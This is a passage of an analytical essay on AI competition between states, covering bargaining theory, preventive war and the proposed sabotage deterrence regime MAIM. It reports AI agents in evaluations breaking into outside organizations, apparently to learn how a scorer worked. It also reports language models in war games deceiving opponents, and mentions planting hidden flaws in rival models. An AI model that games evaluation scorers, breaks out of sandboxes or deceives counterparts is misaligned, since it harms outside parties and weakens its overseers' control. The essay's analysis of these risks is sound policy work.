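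American export controls on AI chips have several gaps. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The law restricts the sale of chips but not their remote use, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Also in January, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Even so, the American share of the world's new AI computing power kept rising in the first half of 2026.

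Chips would matter even more if AIs began to speed up AI research, because both the AIs doing the research and their experiments need chips. A country without enough chips for both might fail to speed up its research even after it had built or stolen an AI capable of doing it, and its rival's relative lead would then grow faster and faster.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would let one state dominate the rest. They picture AI progress as a series of levels and find it plausible that no single step up is enough for dominance. On this view, a state at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage tend instead to imagine a single level at which AI defeats everything below it.

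They also give reasons why a state might not get that far ahead. Advancing the frontier is harder than following it, rivals can steal or distill models, and a state that expects to lose can try to sabotage the leader. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, better AI would change the military balance slowly, because the weapons still have to be built and robotics has progressed slowly.

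The most serious reply is that a strong feedback loop could let the leader advance 15 levels while the follower advances one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. This is a good reason not to race, but it does little to show that a lead couldn't be decisive, because it doesn't address what would happen if the leader kept control. Even if the leader lost control, its AI might still defeat the rival.

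A more convincing objection is that turning better AI into military force takes time. A weapons program that needs two years of physical testing would take much longer than a four-month lead lasts, even if the leader's AI were sixteen times as capable. Disarming a nuclear rival would probably also require large numbers of new satellites, underwater drones or interceptors. The leader would have to stay well ahead for years, which recent experience suggests is unlikely unless it can keep the follower short of chips.

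Anthropic claims that a government could put new software abilities, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drones, into use within weeks. Some evidence from cyber defense supports this. With early access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

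A lead of months could bring real gains in espionage and cyber conflict but probably wouldn't be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on a superintelligence finding some way to do without factories and test ranges, and there is little evidence for or against that.

### Economic dominance without war

A state might outgrow its rivals instead of disarming them. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against this, because no government can credibly threaten nuclear war over another country's faster growth. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand, perhaps by turning their AI superiority into a lasting advantage.

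A short lead would bring only a small economic gain. Suppose AI workers raise annual growth from 3% to 30%, and one country gets them four months before a second country does. By the time the second country gets them, the first country's economy has grown about 8% relative to the second's, and that advantage stays the same if both then grow equally fast. If the second country never gets AI workers and keeps growing at 3%, the first country's economy grows tenfold relative to the second's in ten years. If AI workers raise growth only to 10%, the relative gain over those ten years is about twofold. Economic dominance would therefore require both extraordinary growth and a second country that stays without comparable AI for many years.

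There is little sign of such growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

A lead could last longer if better AI earned more money, which bought more chips, which produced still better AI. This is already happening inside companies. AI firms' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide most of the money they spend. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback within AI research, and politics can slow it further. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

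The country with the best AI might not gain the most from it. Anthropic warns that China could put slightly weaker models to use faster in its own economy, and sell poorer countries cheap AI services that run on older chips. According to Caixin Global, the United States leads in private AI investment, while China leads in robots. Robots could matter a great deal because AI workers need machines to make goods.

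A state with an economy ten times as large as its rival's could outspend the rival on weapons, attract its allies and decide who gets the best chips and medicines. It still might not get its way on matters the rival considered vital, as the United States has found with Russia. Economic dominance would therefore not give it a decisive strategic advantage at first. Over decades, however, the state could pay for satellites, interceptors and factories, which it would not have time to build with a lead of only a few months.

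## Uncertainty about who would win

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two governments in a dispute would do better to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out an influential model of why they sometimes fight anyway. In a simple example, two people can either split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so a fight is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

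In the general form of the model, two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *a* and *b*, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is as wide as the war's total cost, *a* + *b*, so such a deal exists whenever war costs anything. The model assumes that leaders don't seek risk for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other or trade one issue for another. Rival AI powers could, for example, trade access to chips for concessions elsewhere.

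When states go to war, something must therefore have stopped them from reaching a deal. One obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a state that is gaining power can't credibly promise to show restraint later. The other is that each state knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate it.

### When both sides expect to win

In the example Amodei gave Patel, each side puts its own chance of winning at 90%. A will refuse any share below 0.9 − *a*, and B any share below 0.9 − *b*. They can agree only if these minimums add up to 1 or less, so the costs of war, *a* + *b*, must total at least 0.8. In the $100 case, each person would hold out for $70 and no split would work. If fighting cost each of them $40 instead of $20, each would hold out for $50, and only an even split would work.

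| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Total cost of war needed for a deal, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than zero |
| 60% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

Nuclear weapons can raise the expected harm from war far above these levels. Suppose each leader regards a nuclear war as a hundred times worse than losing the dispute. If each sees a 0.4% chance that the war will turn nuclear, the expected harm to each side is 0.4 times that of losing the dispute, or 0.8 times in total. Two governments that were both 90% sure of winning could still reach a deal, even if conventional fighting did them no harm.

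This protection would weaken if a leader believed that AI had made a disarming first strike possible. But in this example, the leader would have to put the risk of retaliation below 0.4%, which is hard to justify for an attack that nobody can rehearse. The greater danger is probably that leaders believe whoever wins the AI race will dominate the loser for good, because losing may then look almost as bad as a nuclear war. If they consider nuclear war only twice as bad as losing, each has to see a 20% risk of it before the total cost reaches 0.8. Talk of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore make war more likely even if no such advantage exists.

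### Why rivals don't simply compare notes

If two governments disagree about who would win, both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to show why they often can't. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%, so a deal acceptable to both sides would have required their expected combined losses from fighting to be at least 45% of the value of the prize.

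Japan's spies had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region. Japan also knew much better than Russia did how good its recently reformed army was. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about that army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

Statements alone rarely settle the matter because a bluffing government would make the same ones. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a weaker or less determined one would avoid, such as mobilizing its army, and such actions can bring war closer.

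### What makes AI power hard to count

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. During the Cold War, an analyst could count missile silos in satellite photographs, and a silo had only one purpose. The AI workers in a data center might be writing advertisements or searching for flaws in a rival's air defenses, and they could switch from one to the other without any visible change.

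Test scores only partly resolve this uncertainty. Kimi K3, for example, once completed a long simulated network attack but never fully exploited the target in a separate set of tasks. An American planner could find the first result alarming and the second reassuring. Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. Pruet and colleagues note that, with enough computing power, a reasoning model can do many tasks that it can't do at low effort. A rival that tests a published model with little computing power therefore can't tell what a government could do with the same model and a whole data center.

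Even people with access to the same facts disagree widely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

Secret break-ins can also make a state misjudge its chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its networks. Suppose its generals estimate a 60% chance of winning, which would have been right before the break-in, while the intruder correctly puts its own chance at 80%. The two estimates add up to 140%, although only one of them is wrong. The intruder could correct the victim's mistake by revealing the break-in, but the victim would then repair its networks.

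Most older weapons still work after a rival learns about them. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States learned that the Soviets could build one, but the test used up only that bomb. A software flaw usually becomes useless to an attacker soon after the other side learns of it, at least on systems that operators can update.

A state could reveal some of the flaws it has found to prove that it has more. If it had 25 that its rival hadn't found, it could reveal one and hint at the other 24, but a state that had found only one could do the same. To be convincing, the stronger state might have to reveal ten. It would then lose much of its advantage, and its rival might find some of the remaining 15 by looking for similar mistakes. The stronger state would often do better to stay silent, and its rival would then go on underestimating it.

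### Whether rational rivals would learn from each other

The idea that rational governments go to war because both expect to win faces a serious objection. As Fearon notes, Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that two rational people must have the same estimate if they start from the same assumptions and openly know each other's estimates and that both are rational. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay applied this reasoning to war in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). They argued that a rival's willingness to fight is itself information, which should make a rational government less confident.

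Suppose each state's AI workforce is either strong or weak, and each state knows only its own. A strong workforce always beats a weak one, and two equal ones have even chances. Each state believes its rival has an 80% chance of being weak. A state with a strong workforce then puts its chance of winning at 90%, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If both states are strong, both will estimate 90%, and neither has reasoned incorrectly. But if each then sees the other prepare for war instead of giving way, it should conclude that its rival is strong too. Both estimates fall to 50%, and the two states can make a deal.

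Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this conclusion depends on how a war starts. In Fey and Ramsay's model, both sides have to choose war, so either can back out at the last moment. But in most real crises one side can start a war by itself.

With the same numbers, suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a strong State A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A demands everything, a weak rival gives in and a strong one fights, which leaves A with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On average A gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. If A instead offers 0.4, which even a strong rival would accept, it keeps only 0.6. A rational government would therefore demand everything and accept a 20% risk of war. If the rival refused, A would learn that it was strong and would want to reduce its demand. A could do so if the two were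 still talking, but not if the rival refused by attacking.

Fey and Ramsay's argument is most reassuring about slow crises, in which each government can watch the other mobilize and reconsider. A cyberattack prepared by AI workers might give no such warning. Aumann's result also requires both sides to start from the same assumptions, and governments that have never seen a war between AI workforces have little shared experience on which to base those assumptions.

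### Whether AI could reduce misjudgment

If misjudgment leads to war, better forecasts might prevent some wars, as Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before very capable AI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have come, and that getting through it quickly would be safer as long as the main powers can observe each other's progress. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

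Kreps expects advanced AI to work as a kind of simulator for statecraft. A leader considering a blockade could ask how it would affect politics in the rival country, or how likely the rival was to respond through proxies. Governments and companies would keep their own systems, but could agree on common assumptions, stress tests and formats for results. If American and Chinese systems then made similar forecasts, diplomats would have a shared starting point. Kreps considers uniformity an advantage here, although critics complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

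Such a simulator would help with disagreements caused by the complexity of war, but much less with those caused by secrecy. If each government entered its own hidden strengths and knew nothing of its rival's, two identical programs could still give each government a 90% chance of winning. Kreps accepts that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also warns that the systems could share false assumptions, or make errors that build up over a series of decisions. She suggests tracking computing power and energy use to make progress easier to observe. This would show roughly how much work a rival's AI could do, but not what the work was.

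Her timetable may also be too long. She assumed in 2025 that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. If it comes much sooner, the ambiguous period will be short, as she recommends, but governments will have less time to agree on common tests and learn to trust them.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers cannot stage a war between two AI workforces, but they can ask AI models to play national leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself.

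In every turn, each player assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose what it would actually do. The options ranged from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Payne scored them on a scale that went up to 1,000 but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. But only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

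The models' predictions about their opponents are the most relevant result for mutual optimism. In games without a deadline, the average error ranged from 85 points for Claude to 149 for Gemini. When the models underestimated an opponent, the average error was larger, at 135 to 179 points. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

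GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. Its opponents had accurately predicted restraint from its earlier play, but those predictions failed when it faced certain defeat. Human intelligence services could similarly misjudge a rival that had been cautious for years.

The games in which a model played itself are only weak evidence that similar systems will avoid escalating against each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Two copies of Claude mostly treated each other's threats as credible but escalated anyway, and their game ended after seven turns. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that similar reasoning on both sides doesn't guarantee caution.

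This is better evidence about the advice that AI systems might give than about how human leaders would behave. The models had nothing to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Some scenarios also encouraged aggression by including the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". There were no human players for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

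AI companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. That would make biases in the advice harder to correct for, because even these three models had different ones. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too little aggression and Gemini too much.

### When an accident looks like an attack

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a miscommunication or an unauthorized act. Only the player who had the accident knew it was an accident. At least one occurred in 86% of the games. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a smaller nuclear campaign in one case and a final warning in the other. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents. After one accident, Gemini decided to let its opponent keep believing that Gemini was more reckless than it was.

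Real AI agents have had accidents of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations because of misconfigured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government sites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026).

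Suppose agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry. Investigators in Beijing would find hundreds of coordinated intruders running on an American company's computers. The true explanation, that the agents were trying to work out how a test was scored, would sound like a poor excuse. Washington would deny the attack even if it had ordered it, so Beijing would have little reason to believe a denial.

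The American government itself might not know the truth. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. A crisis could escalate a long way in a week, and the sender could report only what it knew through a channel for AI incidents.

The danger would depend heavily on which system the agents entered. Agents in a ministry's email could steal secrets, and China would probably treat the break-in as espionage, which states usually tolerate. But the same kind of access to a military network would let them disable it later. If China found the agents in the systems that carry its nuclear launch orders, its leaders would have to consider whether a first strike was coming.

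Real accidents could also make deliberate attacks easier to deny. After several public cases of agents escaping their owners' control, a government could order an attack and blame it on a faulty test, and its rival would find it harder to prove that the attack was deliberate.

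## Fear of falling behind, preventive attack and threatened sabotage

Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why two states can fight a war even when they agree on who would win. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer its rival a generous deal today, but it can't bind itself to honor the deal once it has the power to demand more. The rival may prefer a preventive attack, fighting now while its chances are still good.

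### Why a promise may not be enough

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future. One state is declining, with a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance later. If the winner takes everything, fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state, minus the costs of war. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it in the present is everything in dispute, worth 1. After that, the declining state can count only on what it could win by fighting later, which is 10% of 9, or 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to it, and only costs above 3.1 will keep it from attacking.

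Both states could do better than war if the rising state gave up the present and 4 of the future's 9. Its rival would get as much as it expects from war, and neither would suffer the damage of fighting. But once the rising state has a 90% chance of winning, it has no reason to hand over 4 when 0.9 would be enough to avoid a war, and no court can make it hand over the rest.

Let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning now, *q* its chance later, and *F* the value of the future when the present is worth 1. The state gains by attacking if the damage it would suffer is less than (*p* − *q*)*F* − (1 − *p*). The first term is what it loses by waiting, and the second is the most its rival can concede today to make up for that loss.

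Nuclear weapons can easily make war damaging enough to deter a preventive attack. If the declining state would lose 100 in a nuclear war, or ten times the value of everything in dispute, a 3.1% chance of one is enough to deter it from attacking. All-out preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore unlikely, but a smaller attack that seems less risky could still be tempting.

Powell found that the same difficulty arises when states dispute something that is itself a source of power. If the United States sold China chips in return for political concessions, China could run more AI workers, and the United States would have to trust China not to use them to take the concessions back.

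In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers one way the United States could bind itself before it became dominant. Washington could require its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a model without this rule. Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. Beijing would also need some way to know that the models in secret data centers followed the published rule.

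### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

Pruet and colleagues imagine one nation that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. Abrupt gains give the follower more reason to attack than gradual ones do. "Spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow fields such as cybersecurity, falls between these two cases.

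The table applies Powell's reasoning to these cases and to one more, in which the leader expects to lose its advantage.

| Change in a state's chance of winning | Value of fighting now, before costs | Best peaceful offer | Costs needed to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% at once | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| From 50% to 10% over ten equal periods | 5 | 5.1 | none |
| From 50% to 40% at once | 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
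| From 90% to 50% at once | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the state ends up as weak as in the first, but its chance of winning falls only to about 46% after one period. It can therefore accept all of that period's value from its rival and still have nearly as good a chance of winning the rest. The rival can make a similar offer in every later period, so the speed of the shift matters more than its size.

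Uneven gains could resemble the third row, because a state that falls behind in hacking may still have its ships, factories and missiles. But if it falls behind in undersea sensing and its nuclear deterrent depends on hidden submarines, the loss could be as abrupt as in the first row. Pruet and colleagues also note that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at about the same time. If this continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many first.

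In the last row, the leader is the declining state if its advantage is temporary, and it has slightly more reason to attack than the follower in the first row. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a RAND paper on an Argentine university's website, also raises the possibility that a state that had already built advanced AI might attack to protect its dominance. Leads in AI have so far lasted months, so this danger deserves at least as much attention as an attack by a desperate follower. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly this way in the 1940s, which is a reassuring precedent.

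An expert-level AI workforce would shift the balance between states mostly gradually, but a sudden improvement in hacking or in finding truck-mounted missiles could upset it within weeks.

### What states have done before

In 1914 Germany's leaders feared an army program that Russia expected to complete by 1917. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, the chief of the general staff told him in the spring that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war that summer, but it is one of the clearest examples of the reasoning Powell describes.

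Japan's chances in a war against the United States were getting worse in 1941. The United States had begun a naval expansion that Japan couldn't match, and then cut off the oil that Japan's fleet needed. Japanese leaders chose to attack while they still had fuel. American chip controls also withhold something China needs to compete, but the parallel is limited because a lack of chips slows China's AI development without disabling the military forces it already has.

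The nuclear age offers closer parallels. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear weapons program and sounded out Moscow about acting together. The Soviets showed no interest, and in 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb that October. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear facilities in the Middle East, but never in a country that already had the bomb.

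Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as running computers. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. But they think either state might risk war if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

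The danger therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, presents a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war. Burdette and Demelash rate the risk much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. The newsletter Import AI argues that their findings pose a dilemma, because telling officials how powerful AI may become helps them prepare but could also persuade them that they have to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay by Michael Mazarr, reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, the belief that would make an attack most likely is not yet common among officials in Beijing.

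### The case for threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the fear of falling behind could keep the peace. They proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

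One argument begins with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, and because the state expects this, it should decide not to start.

A bid for sole dominance is supposed to trigger sabotage, but ordinary uses of AI are not. The most obvious sign of such a bid would be AI that improves itself with little human help. The response could start with espionage and escalate to secret interference with a training run, such as corrupting its data or code. Next would come cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then missile strikes. Delaney adds options at both ends of this range. Near the low end, a state could secretly hire criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. At the high end, it could explode a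 nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country.

A threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation in one respect: sabotage would directly help the state that carried it out, by removing the danger from its rival's AI project. A state that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating, so its threat depends on anger, honor or orders given in advance. Data centers are also large and easy to find, and wrecking one costs far less than building it.

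Hendrycks and colleagues expect the regime to need maintenance. They want states to explain how they would escalate, develop ways to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Delaney separates two claims that critics have often confused. The descriptive claim is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop states from racing to superintelligence. The normative claim is that states should strengthen this arrangement because it offers the safest likely path.

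Hendrycks and colleagues claimed in their paper that MAIM already describes the present situation, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they expected it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. The later claim is easier to defend. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't sound like the view of a government that expects China to sabotage its data centers if it tries to win.

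For the descriptive claim to hold as a forecast, three things must happen. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, it must respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these steps probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones, which multiply to about 25%. This estimate is a personal judgment, and small changes in the probabilities affect it greatly. If all three were 80%, the result would be 51%, and if all three were 50%, it would be about 13%. Because his second step requires actual sabotage, the estimate may leave out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone is enough.

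To assess the normative claim, Delaney compares sabotage that escalates to nuclear war, a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly escape human control without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but people who think engineers can solve that problem quickly, or who dread a future shared with the Chinese Communist Party, would not.

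### Whether rivals could see the trigger

A state can't punish a bid for superintelligence that it doesn't notice. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives the most detailed version of this objection. Spies can watch for chips, data centers and electricity use, but better algorithms leave no such traces. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the company was publicly known and American intelligence had followed Chinese AI for years.

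Monitoring could also produce false alarms. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when the chips were for a national cloud service. Suppose a rival makes a true bid for dominance once in 50 years, and an intelligence agency detects 90% of such bids but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Fewer than one in six of its alarms would then be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

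Better evidence would help, but rapid progress leaves less time to collect it. Mutual suspicion could make this worse, according to the AI Frontiers commentary, because each government may expect the other to attack a rival it believes is close to superintelligence, and conclude that it should attack first. Spying on a rival's laboratory also reveals how to copy its work, so the victim can't easily tell whether the spy is monitoring its progress or trying to overtake it.

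Delaney is more optimistic about China's ability to monitor American AI development, because American companies have weak security, AI has improved fairly steadily, and he expects any intelligence explosion to take months or years. He thinks China could still miss one, because many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might report exactly what American laboratories were doing while leaders in Beijing failed to see why it mattered.

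Although Chinese laboratories' open-weight models reveal a good deal, the laboratories have close ties to the state and are harder to infiltrate than American ones. An American threat to sabotage China's AI could therefore rest on worse information than a Chinese threat to sabotage America's.

### How much time sabotage would buy

Stuxnet damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have been counterproductive, because Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret weapons program. But Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

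Data centers might recover quickly if the chip supply survived. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips is growing 2.6-fold a year, roughly the recent world rate, and an attack destroys half of it without affecting new deliveries. The country would be back to its original number of chips in about five months, or about eight if the attack destroyed 90%. Full recovery would take longer, since new chips need buildings, cooling and power, and the grid connections might take years to replace.

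A state that wanted a lasting delay would therefore do better to attack the supply of chips. As Rendall and colleagues note, much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could slow American AI without a missile strike on the United States, but it might well start the war that covert sabotage was supposed to avoid.

Sabotage can also work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or just claim that it had. The Pentagon might then hesitate to use the model for anything important until engineers had checked it, and nobody knows how to check a large model thoroughly. For a state that mainly fears a rival's military use of AI, making the rival distrust its model for a few months could be nearly as useful as disabling its machines for that long.

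Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones on average, so sabotage that delayed American laboratories by six months would almost let China catch up, if its own laboratories kept working. But Delaney expects this to provoke the strongest American response, because China would be wrecking its rival's AI while building its own. Sabotage aimed at a joint slowdown would be easier for the United States to accept, but both programs would have to stop, and each government would need a way to check that the other had done so.

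The less a delay is worth, the less risk a state can rationally take to get it. In the earlier example, a state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 10%. Suppose its share of the future follows its chance of winning, and nuclear war would be a loss of 100 units. Sabotage that kept its chance at 50% permanently would be worth 3.6 units, so the state could rationally accept up to a 3.6% risk of war. Sabotage that kept its chance at 50% for only a ninth of the future would be worth 0.4 units, so the state could accept only a 0.4% risk.

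### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis compares MAIM with established conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. To deter a rival, a state must communicate a red line, threaten consequences for crossing it, and make the threat credible. Abecassis finds that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

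He compares it with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for an international ban on advanced AI development, which the signatories would enforce by airstrike on a rogue data center if necessary. Yudkowsky's proposal also depends on finding a point at which outsiders can detect and stop a dangerous project. But under a treaty the states would agree on that point beforehand, whereas under MAIM each state could have its own.

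It would be hard to say exactly where a red line at self-improving AI falls, though that seems the natural place to draw one. Cunningham and colleagues did not have enough data to say firmly whether AI progress already sustains itself. Even if a rival trusted Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, it is not obvious whether the rival should have acted at 5%, at the latest figure of 26% or at a higher one.

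A leader could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. In the earlier example, the declining state loses 3.6 when it falls from 50% to 10%. If the leader spreads this over 40 steps of one percentage point, the declining state loses only 0.09 at each step, which is too little to justify a war. This is a problem for MAIM, because gradual progress makes a preventive attack less likely but also makes the threat of sabotage less convincing.

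*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier essay by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence on similar grounds, since a nuclear attack is a single event that nobody could miss. Delaney has since collected some answers to this objection. NATO has never announced exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. A saboteur can also show what it won't tolerate as it goes, starting with a small cyberattack and leaving time to negotiate before doing anything worse.

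The NATO comparison is only partly convincing. A pilot who comes too close can turn around within seconds, and both sides can follow the aircraft on radar. A company can't quickly show a foreign government that it has stopped a training run or deleted the results. A small cyberattack might also go unnoticed or be mistaken for theft, and then it would not work as a signal.

### Whether the threat is believable

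*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is RAND's main critique of MAIM. Mazarr later restated its argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Using long-range missiles with conventional warheads would also be dangerous, because the country under attack couldn't tell whether they were nuclear until they landed.

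In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that a government at war is willing to target data centers. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and Iran and the United States were already fighting. Bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia in peacetime would be a much larger step, because it would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

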